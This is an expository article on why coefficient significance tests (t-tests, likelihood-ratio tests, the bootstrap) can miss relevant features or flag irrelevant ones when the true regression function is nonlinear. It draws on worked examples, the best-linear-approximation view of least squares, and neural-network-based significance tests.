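# Why t-tests, likelihood-ratio tests and the bootstrap can misjudge which features matter when the true function is nonlinear

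## What does a coefficient test assume, and what is a relevant feature?

Regression is a family of statistical methods for relating an outcome, such as blood pressure or the price of a house, to other measured quantities, called features (or regressors, or covariates). People use it to predict the outcome and to decide which features matter. To decide which features matter, they usually fit a formula that multiplies each feature by a number, its coefficient, and then test whether that coefficient could be zero. The t-test is the most common test because regression software prints it by default. The main alternatives are the likelihood-ratio test and the bootstrap. All of them give a sensible answer when the formula has the right shape. If the true relation is curved, or if the effect of one feature depends on the level of another, the coefficient can be zero for a feature that matters or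 large for one that doesn't.

### A small example

Suppose an analyst wants to explain a household's daily electricity use, Y, in kilowatt-hours, using two features. X₁ is the outdoor temperature, coded as −1 for a cold day, 0 for a mild one and 1 for a hot one, all equally common. X₂ is 1 if the household kept its windows shut that day and 0 if it did not. The household heats on cold days and cools on hot ones, so it uses an average of 15 kWh on both cold and hot days and 10 kWh on mild days. Use on individual days varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 4 kWh. In this example, the windows don't affect electricity use, but the household shuts them on three out of four cold or hot days, chosen at random, and never on mild days.

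The average outcome at each combination of features is the regression function, μ(x) = E[Y | X = x]. Here it runs 15, 10, 15 from cold to hot, whatever the windows are doing. No function of the features predicts Y with a smaller mean squared error than μ, as Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, explains, but the analyst never sees μ. What she fits is a linear model:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + noise

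No values of β₀, β₁ and β₂ make this formula go down and then up again with temperature. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Least squares, the standard fitting method, still returns coefficients. With unlimited data, these would settle at the population coefficients, the values that bring the linear function as close as possible to μ on average (the best linear approximation). In this example, cold and hot days have the same average use, so the slope on temperature is β₁ = 0. All the days with shut windows are cold or hot and average 15 kWh. Of the days with open windows, two thirds are mild, so they average (10 + 10 + 15)/3 = 11.67 kWh. Temperature and windows are uncorrelated, so the coefficient on windows is the difference between these two averages, β₂ = 3.33.

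The analyst, who knows none of this, records 100 days and runs the regression. A typical printout would look like this:

| Feature | Coefficient | Standard error | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Windows shut | 3.33 | 0.87 | 3.83 | 0.0002 |

The standard error estimates how much a coefficient would vary from one sample of 100 days to the next. The null hypothesis is the claim under test, here that a population coefficient is zero. The p-value is the probability of a t at least as far from zero as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a small p-value is evidence against the whole set of assumptions and does not show which of them failed.

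By convention, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below 0.05. The size of a test is the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, which should be 5 percent at this threshold. Power is the probability of rejecting a false one, and it depends on the sample size, the noise and the coefficient. In a simulation in the course notes *Conducting Inference*, a true coefficient of 0.5 was significant in only about 34 percent of samples of 100, because the noise had a standard deviation of 3.

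In the house example, the windows would be significant in about 97 percent of 100-day samples. Temperature would be significant in about 5 percent, the same rate as for a column of coin flips, and collecting more days of data would not raise that rate.

### Three claims about a feature

"This feature does not matter" can mean at least three things, which people often run together. Write X_j for the feature in question.

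- Full independence: once the other features are known, the whole distribution of Y is the same at every value of X_j.
- Mean independence: once the other features are known, the average of Y is the same at every value of X_j. In other words, μ does not depend on X_j.
- Zero coefficient: the population coefficient β_j is zero.

Full independence implies mean independence, because identical distributions have identical averages whenever those averages exist. The converse is not true. If the household's use were more erratic at weekends but the same on average, the day of the week would satisfy mean independence but violate full independence. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that the two coincide when Y can only be 0 or 1. The average of Y is then the probability of a 1, which determines the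 whole distribution.

A zero coefficient neither implies independence nor follows from it, as the house example shows. Temperature has β₁ = 0 but violates mean independence, and therefore full independence. The windows have β₂ = 3.33 even though they satisfy full independence. Lundborg and colleagues give a simpler example of a useful feature with a zero coefficient, in which X is standard normal and Y = X² plus noise, so X and Y have zero covariance although X helps predict Y.

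When the linear model is correct, a zero coefficient means nearly the same thing as an irrelevant feature. If μ is linear and β_j = 0, then μ does not depend on X_j. If β_j is not zero, and X_j can still vary once the other features are fixed, then μ changes with X_j. So a zero coefficient is equivalent to mean independence. It is also equivalent to full independence when the features affect Y only through μ, as they do in the textbook model, where the noise has the same distribution everywhere. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a zero coefficient and full independence are equivalent for generalized linear models, which also include logistic regression.

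Their proof requires that no feature be perfectly predictable from the rest, and they show why with a logistic model. In this model, X₂ equals 1 when X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the outcome depends on X₁ + X₂. The model is correct and β₂ = 1, yet X₂ adds no information once X₁ is known.

Candès and colleagues use a strict definition, under which a feature is relevant unless full independence holds. For regression, the mean is a more natural target because it is what the fitted model is meant to predict, as Lee and Zhang (2026) argue in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence*. We therefore call a feature relevant if μ depends on it once the other features are known.

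Under this definition, a feature is relevant exactly when adding it to the others can lower the mean squared error of the best possible predictor. Lundborg and colleagues count this connection to prediction among the definition's attractions. In the house example, the best predictor that uses only the state of the windows has a mean squared error of 18.8. Adding the temperature lowers the error to 16, which is the variance of the noise. The best predictor that uses only the temperature already has an error of 16, and adding the state of the windows does not lower it.

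The condition "once the other features are known" makes the windows irrelevant, because they vary with electricity use but add no information about it beyond what the temperature provides. The condition can also reveal the relevance of a feature that looks useless alone. Candès and colleagues take two fair coins and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them lands heads. Neither coin alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it. Redundant features, however, make each other irrelevant. If the data include the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, neither column is relevant given the other. Candès and colleagues treat this as a technicality because adding a little independent noise to one column removes the problem. But near-duplicates are common in real data, and features that matter a great deal as a group can still each have very little relevance given the others.

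### How the tests reach a verdict

For the t-test, the analyst divides the estimated coefficient by its standard error and compares the ratio with a t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom, where n is the number of observations and p is the number of coefficients, including the intercept. In samples of more than a few dozen, the cut-off at the 5 percent level is close to 1.96. By default, software uses the classical standard error, whose formula assumes that the linear model is correct and the noise variance is constant.

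The likelihood-ratio test fits the model twice, once with the feature and once without it. The likelihood is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under a model, and the test statistic is twice the difference between the two maximized log-likelihoods. If the smaller model is true, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so the analyst rejects the smaller model when the statistic exceeds 3.84. For a linear model with normal noise, the statistic is n·log(1 + t²/(n − p)), which puts the size of the t-value on a different scale. It is 14.1 for the windows and 0.15 for the temperature, so the analyst reaches the same conclusions as with the t-tests.

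With the bootstrap, the analyst draws many datasets of 100 days, with replacement, from her original 100 and refits the regression to each. (Versions differ in what they resample.) If zero falls outside the middle 95 percent of the resulting coefficients, she rejects the hypothesis that the coefficient is zero. The bootstrap tests the same coefficient as the t-test but replaces the standard error formula with the spread of the refitted coefficients.

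Shalizi explains that the null hypothesis behind the printed t-test is that β_j = 0 in a linear model with normal noise that contains only the other features in the regression.

### What the tests take for granted

The textbook model behind the t-test and the usual likelihood-ratio test has four parts:

- linearity: μ is a linear function of the features in the model;
- constant variance: the noise has the same spread at every value of the features;
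- normal noise: the noise follows a bell curve;
- independent observations: the noise on one day carries no information about the noise on another.

Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that the t distribution is exactly right at any sample size when all four assumptions hold. In large samples, some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

The assumption of normal noise matters least. A coefficient estimate is a kind of weighted average of the outcomes, so by the central limit theorem it becomes approximately normal as the sample grows, even if the noise is not. Textbook rules of thumb for the sample size needed run from 15 to 50 observations, but the review *How to Address Non-normality* calls them inaccurate because the number depends on how many features the model has and how skewed the noise is. *Common misconceptions held by health researchers when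 interpreting linear regression assumptions* cautions that heavy tails and extreme outliers can still cause problems. Normality is nonetheless probably the best known of the assumptions, according to *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils*.

Constant variance matters at every sample size if the analyst uses the classical standard error, because without it the formula can be wrong by a factor that does not shrink with more data. The sandwich standard error stays valid in large samples under both unequal variance and nonlinearity. The choice between the two can change whether a feature is judged significant. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six features. The percentage of industrial use had a t-value of 2.82 with the classical standard error and 1.53 with the sandwich.

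Independence also matters at every sample size, and the basic sandwich formula does not correct for dependence between observations. Copying every row of a dataset once leaves the coefficients unchanged but shrinks the standard errors by a factor of about 1.4, so a t-value of 1.5 becomes 2.1 without any new observations. Days in the same cold spell, or pupils in the same class, partly duplicate each other in a similar way.

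The remaining assumption is linearity. The review *Regression assumptions in clinical psychology research practice* groups it with independence as an assumption whose violation can make the estimates biased and inconsistent, meaning that they need not approach the right answer as data accumulate. Shalizi shows that least squares is consistent for the coefficients of the best linear approximation, whatever the shape of μ. Both claims are correct because the first is about estimating the true relationship and the second is about estimating its best linear approximation. With enough days of data, the analyst can estimate β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 3.33 as precisely as she likes, but these coefficients won't show her that temperature drives the electricity bill.

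She also can't tell from the regression table that the relationship is nonlinear. Ding reprints four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. A straight line suits the first, while the points in the second lie along a curve that rises and then bends down. The fitted slope is 0.50 in both, with p-values of 0.00217 and 0.00218. Even a tiny p-value doesn't show that the linear model is correct. Shalizi (2024), in *Testing Parametric Regression Specifications with Nonparametric Regression*, fits a line to 300 points scattered around the curve log(1 + x) and gets a p-value below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. He interprets this as evidence only that a sloped line fits better than a flat one. A separate test comparing the line with a flexible curve rejects the linear model for the same data.

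A coefficient test can therefore miss a relevant feature, like the temperature, and flag an irrelevant one, like the windows. Both results are correct about the coefficients, since β₁ is zero and β₂ is 3.33. But a test can also have the wrong error rate for the hypothesis about the coefficient. If the standard error is wrong, the analyst will reject β_j = 0 more or less often than the nominal 5 percent of the time when β_j is zero.

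## What does a coefficient measure when the true function is nonlinear?

With unlimited data, the analyst's coefficients would converge to 0 for the temperature and 3.33 for the windows. Both values come from a formula that holds for any regression function μ, linear or not. The formula shows that a coefficient depends on both the shape of μ and the distribution of the features.

### The best linear approximation

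Collect the features in a vector X = (1, X₁, …, X_p), where the leading 1 takes care of the intercept, and write β′X for the linear function β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + β_pX_p. The best linear approximation uses the β that minimizes the mean squared error E[(Y − β′X)²] over the population. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero, which gives one equation per coefficient:

E[X(Y − β′X)] = 0, or equivalently E[XX′]β = E[XY]

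Among cases that share the same features x, the average of xY is xμ(x). Averaging over all x gives E[XY] = E[Xμ(X)], and therefore

β = E[XX′]⁻¹ E[Xμ(X)]

The derivation assumes only that the variances are finite and that no feature is an exact linear function of the others. If μ is linear, β contains the coefficients of μ. Otherwise, β still exists, and some statisticians call it the projection parameter, as in *Inference for Projection Parameters in Linear Regression* (2023).

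For the house, the three equations are

- β₀ + 0.5β₂ = 13.33 (the average of μ)
- 0.67β₁ = 0 (the average of X₁μ)
- 0.5β₀ + 0.5β₂ = 7.5 (the average of X₂μ)

and the solution is β₀ = 11.67, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 3.33. The second right-hand side is zero because a cold day contributes −15 and a hot day +15.

The least squares estimate converges to β because it replaces the two expectations in the formula with averages over the data, which converge to those expectations as the sample grows. Kuchibhotla, Brown and Buja (2018), in *Model-free Study of Ordinary Least Squares Linear Regression*, call this reasoning "upside down" because it starts with the estimator and works out what it estimates, whereas textbook reasoning starts with a model and then derives a way to estimate it.

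### Three parts of the outcome

Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Models as Approximations I*, the published version of their 2014 paper, split the outcome into three parts:

Y = β′X + η(X) + ε

The first is the best linear approximation. The second, η(X) = μ(X) − β′X, is the gap between the regression function and that approximation, which they call the nonlinearity. The third, ε = Y − μ(X), is the noise. The split involves no assumptions, since each part is defined by subtraction. In the house example, the first two parts are as follows (in kWh):

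| Day | Share of days | Linear part | μ | Nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, windows open | 1/3 | 11.67 | 10 | −1.67 |
| Cold or hot, windows open | 1/6 | 11.67 | 15 | 3.33 |
| Cold or hot, windows shut | 1/2 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The noise averages zero at every combination of features, so it is uncorrelated with every function of them, including squares and products. The equations that define β guarantee only that the nonlinearity averages zero overall and is uncorrelated with each feature in the model. Because the nonlinearity is a function of the features, it cannot be independent of them unless it is zero everywhere. The noise may also depend on the features, because its spread can change with x.

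Least squares makes the correlation between the residuals and each feature zero in every sample, whatever μ looks like, so an analyst can't detect nonlinearity from those correlations. Plotting the residuals against temperature would help her see it, because they average −1.67 on mild days and 0.83 on cold and hot ones.

Nonlinearity also causes errors in the linear model's predictions. For a mild day with the windows open, the model predicts 1.67 kWh too much, and more data will not reduce that error. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) note in *Assumption Lean Regression* that such errors average out to zero over future days, provided those days have the same mix of features as the days used to fit the model.

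### One coefficient at a time

The matrix formula gives all the coefficients at once, but a second formula is more useful for testing a single feature. It uses R_j, the part of X_j left over after subtracting the best linear prediction of X_j based on the other features. R_j averages zero and is uncorrelated with all the other features.

Now multiply both sides of the three-part split by R_j and take expectations. Every term of β′X drops out except β_jX_j, because R_j is uncorrelated with the rest. The nonlinearity drops out because R_j is a linear combination of the features, and the noise drops out because R_j is a function of them. That leaves E[YR_j] = β_j E[X_jR_j]. Since X_j is R_j plus a linear function of the other features, E[X_jR_j] = E[R_j²]. And since the noise has dropped out, μ(X) can stand in for Y on the left:

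β_j = Cov(μ(X), R_j) / Var(R_j)

So β_j is the slope from a regression of μ on the part of X_j that the other features do not linearly predict. The windows are uncorrelated with the temperature, so R₂ is X₂ − 0.5. Its variance is 0.25 and its covariance with μ is 0.833, so the slope is 0.833/0.25 ≈ 3.33 again.

If μ is linear, β_j is the average difference in Y for a one-unit difference in X_j when all the other features stay the same. This usual reading can fail when μ is nonlinear, because the regression only subtracts a linear prediction from X_j, and what remains can still be related to the other features nonlinearly. For instance, whether the windows are open is uncorrelated with the temperature, even though the household shuts them only on cold and hot days.

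R_j, and therefore β_j, also depends on which other features are in the model. Berk and colleagues point out that adding a correlated feature can reverse a coefficient's sign. In the house example, the two features are uncorrelated, so dropping either one would not change the other's coefficient.

### The same curve with different slopes

Suppose Y = X² plus noise, and X is the only feature, spread uniformly between a and b. Write m = (a + b)/2 for the midpoint and U = X − m for the distance from it. Then

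X² = m² + 2mU + U²

With no other features, the leftover part of X is U. U has zero covariance with the constant m² and a covariance of 2m·Var(U) with 2mU. Its covariance with U² is E[U³], which is zero because U is symmetric around zero. Dividing the sum of these covariances by Var(U) gives a slope of 2m, or a + b.

| Range of X | Slope | Share of the variance of μ that the line explains |
|---|---|---|
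| −1 to 0 | −1 | 94% |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0% |
| −1 to 2 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 94% |
| 9 to 10 | 19 | 99.98% |

The regression function is X² in every row, but the chance of finding a significant slope depends on the range of X. With 100 observations and a noise standard deviation of 1, the slope is significant in about four samples out of five when X runs from 0 to 1, but in only about one out of twenty when X runs over the wider range from −1 to 1. X is equally useful for prediction in both cases. Because X² has the same distribution on both ranges, knowing X lowers the mean squared error of the best possible predictor by 0.089 in each.

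The slope alone doesn't show how well the line fits the curve, either. It is 1 on the range from 0 to 1, where a line fits well, and also on the range from −1 to 2, where a line fits less well because the curve falls before it rises.

In the house example, too, the analyst's linear model is misspecified only because her data include the summer. If she had recorded only cold and mild days, average use would be exactly 10 − 5X₁, which is linear. The population coefficients would be −5 for the temperature and 0 for the windows, and testing whether each coefficient is zero would amount to testing whether average use depends on that feature.

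Buja and colleagues prove more generally that populations sharing a regression function μ all have the same β if μ is linear, but that at least two of them have different β if it is nonlinear. Two studies that use the same features, outcome and model can therefore produce different coefficients even when μ is the same in both. Researchers who combine studies call such differences parameter heterogeneity, and Buja and colleagues suggest differing feature distributions as one possible cause. With a single feature, a reader can spot the difference in distribution by comparing ranges, but two studies with ten features may differ only in how the features vary together, which published summaries rarely show.

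Berk and colleagues describe how this could mislead an analyst within a single study. Women and men in some industry might earn the same on average at each level of education, with pay rising along a curve as education increases. If the two groups have different amounts of education, a line fitted to each will have a different slope. For example, if pay equals X², where X is education, and X runs from 0 to 1 in one group and from 1 to 2 in the other, the slopes would be 1 and 3. The analyst might conclude that employers reward education differently for women and men, when the groups differ only in how much education they have.

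If β depends on the distribution of the features, the analyst has to choose which distribution to use. The definition above uses the population's. Abadie, Imbens and Zheng discuss an alternative that averages over the sample's own values for some of the features, and they argue that it is sometimes more interesting. The two can differ noticeably in small samples. If Y is exactly X², observations at −1, 0 and 1 give a slope of 0, while observations at −0.5, 0.5 and 1 give 0.43. For the second sample, 0.43 is correct if the analyst takes the sample's features as given, but it is an estimation error if she cares about a population spread evenly from −1 to 1, where the slope is 0. The rest of the discussion uses the population version because questions of relevance usually extend beyond the sample.

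### Is the coefficient worth testing?

Much of this goes back to the econometrician Halbert White. In *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980), he wrote the outcome as an unknown function plus noise and studied what least squares estimates when that function need not be linear. He also proved that the sandwich standard error remains valid when the function is nonlinear, as Buja and colleagues recount. An analyst can therefore test β_j = 0 without assuming that the true function is linear, though it is disputed whether she should want to.

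In a 2006 article, reprinted in 2009 as *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”*, the statistician David Freedman argued that the sandwich adds little when a model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may fix the standard errors, but the coefficients themselves are probably meaningless, "except perhaps as descriptive statistics". He saw no reason for applied researchers to care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* similarly warns that a misspecified model biases the estimates of nearly everything a researcher might want to know, whichever standard errors she uses.

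Buja and colleagues quote Freedman's objection and reply that the parameter needs a useful interpretation but isn't wrong in itself. They interpret it using the slopes of lines drawn through pairs of data points. With one feature, the least squares slope is the average of these slopes over all pairs, weighted by the squared horizontal distance between the two points. In the population, β_j is the same kind of weighted average, after linear adjustment for the other features.

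In the Los Angeles homelessness data, for example, the coefficient on the percentage of vacant property is 4.6. They would read this to mean that, when comparing two census tracts and adjusting linearly for the other features, the number of homeless people differs on average by between 4 and 5 for each percentage point of difference in vacancy. They admit that this wording is inelegant, but they argue that the textbook reading is odder than it looks, because it compares tracts that match on every other feature, and such pairs may not exist.

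Reading the coefficient as a weighted average of pairwise slopes shows when it is a fair summary. For Y = X² without noise, the slope between points x and x′ is (x² − x′²)/(x − x′) = x + x′. On the range from 0 to 1, every pair has a positive slope, and the weighted average of 1 describes the overall direction well. On the range from −1 to 1, half the pairs slope up and half slope down, and the average of 0 describes almost none of them. Buja and colleagues mention this case and accept that it has no overall direction. In the sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), they call slopes "perfectly meaningful" when μ is linear.

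Analysts also have practical reasons to keep a linear model they know is imperfect. Berk and colleagues warn that transforming variables and adding terms until the fit looks right will invalidate the tests run afterwards. A theory may call for a particular formula, or the features that would complete the model may be unavailable. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) makes the related argument that if any model economists can take to the data is almost certainly wrong, it is natural to look for the least bad fit.

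Gao and Ding (2026), in *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*, agree with Freedman that researchers must verify that a misspecified model's parameters have a meaningful interpretation before using the model for inference. They accept that least squares finds the best linear approximation, but even the best linear approximation may still be poor.

The clearest setting where a coefficient does pass this check is a randomized experiment. Let C be 1 for people who receive a treatment and 0 for the others, with a coin flip deciding who gets it. C is then independent of every other feature, so its leftover part is C − 0.5, and the formula for a single coefficient reduces to the average outcome with treatment minus the average without it. This difference is the average effect of the treatment, whatever the shape of μ. The windows example resembles this setting because X₂ is also 0 or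 1, equally often, and is uncorrelated with the temperature. But the household did not set X₂ by flipping a coin. If it had, X₂ would have been independent of the temperature and β₂ would have been 0.

Both sides accept the algebra, and which is right depends on how the analyst uses β_j. Buja and colleagues have a good case for using it to describe the overall direction of a relationship that mostly runs one way, but a much weaker one for using it to judge whether a feature matters. The best linear approximation fails at this second task in the house example, even though Berk and colleagues suggest that a poor fit is easier to tolerate when the main concern is to identify important variables.

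## When does a coefficient test miss a feature that matters?

A larger sample usually makes a test more likely to detect a feature that matters, but not if the feature's population coefficient is exactly zero. The coefficient is β_j = Cov(μ(X), R_j) / Var(R_j), where R_j is the part of X_j that the other features do not linearly predict, so it is zero whenever μ(X) is uncorrelated with R_j. This can happen to a relevant feature when its effect is symmetric about the feature's centre or changes direction with the level of another feature.

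### Effects that cancel

Temperature in the house example has a symmetric effect, since average use is the same on cold and hot days. Suppose that X_j is independent of the other features, so that R_j is X_j minus its mean. Suppose also that the distribution of X_j is symmetric about its mean and that μ is the same at equal distances on either side. Each value of X_j and its mirror image then have the same μ and opposite values of R_j, so their contributions to the covariance cancel and β_j = 0. The same argument applies to X², |X| and cos(X) when X has mean zero, however large the effect is.

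A coefficient test can miss a feature whose effect depends on another feature. Suppose a coin flip decides who gets a drug in a trial, and the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in patients who carry a certain gene variant and raises it by 10 in everyone else. The coefficient on a randomized treatment is its average effect, so if half the patients are carriers, the drug's coefficient is zero. The variant does nothing without the drug, but its coefficient is −10, because carriers have pressures 20 points lower than non-carriers among treated patients and the same pressures among untreated ones. The regression would find the variant significant but not the drug. If only 30 percent of patients were carriers, the drug's coefficient would be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and a large enough trial would detect it, even though the drug would affect each patient the same way as before.

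The same thing happens with products of numerical features. If μ = X₂X₃ and the two features are independent, then Cov(X₂X₃, X₂) = E[X₃]Var(X₂), so β₂ is the mean of X₃. It is zero whenever X₃ has mean zero, whatever the distribution of X₂. Lundborg and colleagues give complex interactions as their example of when a coefficient test may have poor power.

When β_j = 0, more data doesn't help the test detect the feature, because the estimated coefficient and its standard error both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The t-value keeps roughly the same distribution at every large sample size, and the test still rejects in about 5 percent of samples. When β_j is not zero, the estimate approaches β_j while the standard error keeps shrinking, so the t-value grows with √n and the power approaches 100 percent.

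Real data will rarely produce exact cancellation, but near-cancellation also makes a feature hard to detect. If Y = X² plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and X is uniform between −1 and 1.1, the slope of the best-fitting line is 0.1. A t-test would detect that slope in only about 10 percent of samples of 100 observations. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 2,400 observations.

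### A simulation with six missed features

Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, built a simulation that contains both kinds of cancellation. They drew eight independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and generated the outcome as

Y = 8 + X₁² + X₂X₃ + cos(X₄) + exp(X₅X₆) + 0.1X₇ + noise

The noise was normal with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and each dataset had 100,000 observations. X₈ does not appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant. The t-test from a linear regression and two versions of a test based on a neural network were run on 250 such datasets, all at the 5 percent level. The last three columns show the share of datasets in which each test rejected its null hypothesis.

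| Feature | Term in μ | β_j | t-test | Network test (series) | Network test (discretization) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁² | 0 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | X₂X₃ | 0 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| X₃ | X₂X₃ | 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| X₄ | cos(X₄) | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| X₅ | exp(X₅X₆) | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| X₆ | exp(X₅X₆) | 0 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| X₇ | 0.1X₇ | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₈ | none | 0 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0 |

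The zeros in the β_j column follow from symmetry. Because the features are independent and have mean zero, R_j = X_j, and β_j is zero if μ is uncorrelated with X_j. Only the term of μ containing X_j can contribute to their covariance, because the other terms are independent of X_j.

- X₁² and cos(X₄) take the same value at x and −x, so mirror-image pairs cancel.
- X₂X₃ has zero covariance with X₂ because X₃ averages zero, and the other way round.
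- exp(X₅X₆) stays the same if X₅ and X₆ both change sign. Pairing each point with the one where both signs are reversed makes the contributions cancel for X₅, and likewise for X₆.

So the t-test gave the correct result for all eight coefficients, apart from a few false rejections of β_j = 0. Buja and colleagues show that nonlinearity adds sampling variation to the estimates. The classical standard error can understate this variation, which is partly why some rejection rates are above 5 percent. But the results for X₁ to X₆ look much like the result for X₈, so an analyst could not have told the six relevant features from the irrelevant one.

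The coefficient test detected only X₇, the least useful of the relevant features for prediction. When Horel and Giesecke left X₇ out of their neural network, the mean squared error rose by 0.0035, compared with 0.130 when they left out X₅. The best linear approximation explains less than 1 percent of the variance of μ. On new data, the linear model had a mean squared error of 0.35, while the network's was 0.00031, close to the noise variance of 0.0001.

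Horel and Giesecke conclude that misspecification can hurt inference. Their design is an extreme case, because they chose a function and a feature distribution for which six of the seven effects cancel exactly. It shows that a t-test can miss nearly every feature that matters, even with 100,000 observations and almost no noise, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Squaring the slope

Their own test replaces the coefficient with the average squared slope of μ in the direction of X_j:

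λ_j = E[(∂μ/∂x_j)²]

Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. The slope of X₁² is 2X₁, which averages zero, but its square averages 4/3. If μ is linear, λ_j is β_j². If μ is smooth and the features can take any combination of values in their range, λ_j is zero only when μ does not depend on X_j, so λ_j = 0 is the hypothesis that X_j is irrelevant.

To estimate λ_j, Horel and Giesecke fit a neural network with one hidden layer, compute its slope with respect to X_j at every observation, and average the squares. In the simulation, a network with 25 hidden units gave accurate estimates of 1.31 for X₁, 0.0101 for X₇ (true value 0.1² = 0.01) and 0.0000042 for X₈. The estimate for an irrelevant feature is never exactly zero, because the fitted function always varies slightly with that feature. The analyst therefore needs a threshold that the estimate for an irrelevant feature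 would exceed only 5 percent of the time.

That threshold is hard to find because the large-sample distribution of the estimate, which Horel and Giesecke derive, has no simple formula. They approximate it in two ways. In the series version, they write the distribution in terms of infinite sums of chi-squared variables, keep a limited number of terms, and simulate 10,000 draws. This version also needs a bound on how large and how rough μ can be, which they estimate by adding pure-noise features to the data. In the discretization version, they generate 500 networks with random weights to represent the possible shapes of the estimation error. They give each network a random score, with more variable scores for networks with larger outputs, and record the average squared slope of the network with the highest score. They repeat this 10,000 times to get the threshold.

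Both versions detected all seven relevant features in every dataset, but the series version also flagged X₈, an irrelevant feature, in 35 percent of them, seven times the intended rate. Horel and Giesecke suggest that the approximation understates how much the estimate varies in finite samples.

The discretization version never flagged X₈, a result reported as perfect size. But a test at the 5 percent level should reject a true null hypothesis in about 12 of 250 datasets, so zero rejections suggest that the threshold was too high. That did no harm here because the noise was tiny and the dataset was huge, but with weaker effects or fewer observations, such a threshold would reduce power.

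When the simulation was repeated with correlated features, the test still found all seven relevant features and flagged the irrelevant X₈ in only 0.4 percent of datasets. However, only X₁ and X₂, X₄ and X₇, and X₅ and X₆ were correlated, so X₈ remained independent of the other features. The simulation therefore didn't cover the harder case, in which an irrelevant feature is correlated with relevant ones.

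Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, tested that case with a different way of finding the threshold. They shuffled the values of X_j across observations, retrained the network and recomputed the average squared slope, repeating this 500 times to see how large the statistic gets when X_j has no connection to the outcome. The false rejection rate for an irrelevant feature was 5 percent when the features were independent, 9 percent when they were weakly correlated and 32 percent when strongly correlated. Shuffling X_j also destroys its relationship with the other features, so the shuffled datasets don't reliably show how the statistic behaves in the original one.

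With independent features, their test had much more power than the t-test against nonlinear effects, including one proportional to sin(3X), with X standard normal. This wave is not symmetric about zero, since it takes opposite values at x and −x, but the slope of its best-fitting line is only 3e^(−4.5), or about 0.03, times its amplitude. The slope is small because the curve's rises and falls nearly cancel on average.

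### Effects that always go one way

A miss of this kind is impossible if X_j is independent of the other features and its effect is monotone, which means that raising X_j never lowers μ at any level of the other features (or never raises it). The proof compares pairs of observations. Let m(x) be the average of μ over the other features when X_j = x, and let X and X′ be two independent draws of X_j. Then

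Cov(μ, X_j) = ½ E[(m(X) − m(X′))(X − X′)]

If μ never falls as X_j rises, neither does m, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and their product is never negative. If X_j is relevant, the product is sometimes positive, which makes the covariance, and therefore β_j, positive.

Economists reach the same conclusion by writing the coefficient as a weighted average of the slopes of μ. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2024) shows that all the weights are positive if a shock to the economy, such as a surprise change in interest rates, is independent of everything else that affects the outcome. The coefficient then has the right sign whenever the slopes all have the same sign.

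The weights also affect how easily a test can find a monotone effect. For a single continuous feature, they are largest at the mean and fall to zero at the ends of the range, according to a theorem by Shlomo Yitzhaki. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) extends the theorem to several features. If X is uniform between −1 and 1, the weight at x is ¾(1 − x²). Suppose μ is flat except for a jump of 1 at some threshold, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0, the slope is 0.75, and a t-test on 100 observations would detect it about 99 percent of the time. With the threshold at 0.9, the slope is 0.14, and the same test would detect it about 13 percent of the time. Because μ is monotone, the power approaches 100 percent as the sample grows, but with the threshold at 0.9 it takes about 1,200 observations to reach 80 percent.

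Kunievsky shows that independence can be relaxed to the weaker condition that the average of X_j given the other features is a linear function of them, as it is when all the features are jointly normal. Then β_j is still a weighted average of slopes with no negative weights, and the weights are largest at the levels of the other features where X_j varies most. If the average of X_j is a nonlinear function of the other features, the slopes get less weight and the coefficient gains an extra term, which depends on how the outcome varies with the nonlinear part of that function. This term can cancel a monotone effect of X_j.

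Suppose we change the house example so that shutting the windows saves 3.33 kWh whenever the household does it. This lowers the coefficient on windows from 3.33 to zero. In Kunievsky's terms, the true saving contributes −1.67 to the coefficient, and the nonlinear relationship between windows and temperature contributes +1.67. The coefficient on temperature is still zero. Both features now matter, but an analyst with a million days of data would probably find neither significant.

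### Functions of one linear combination

A result that goes back to the statistician David Brillinger allows correlated features and a function of unknown shape. It assumes that μ depends on the features only through one weighted sum, called the index:

μ(X) = g(Z), where Z = γ₁X₁ + … + γ_pX_p

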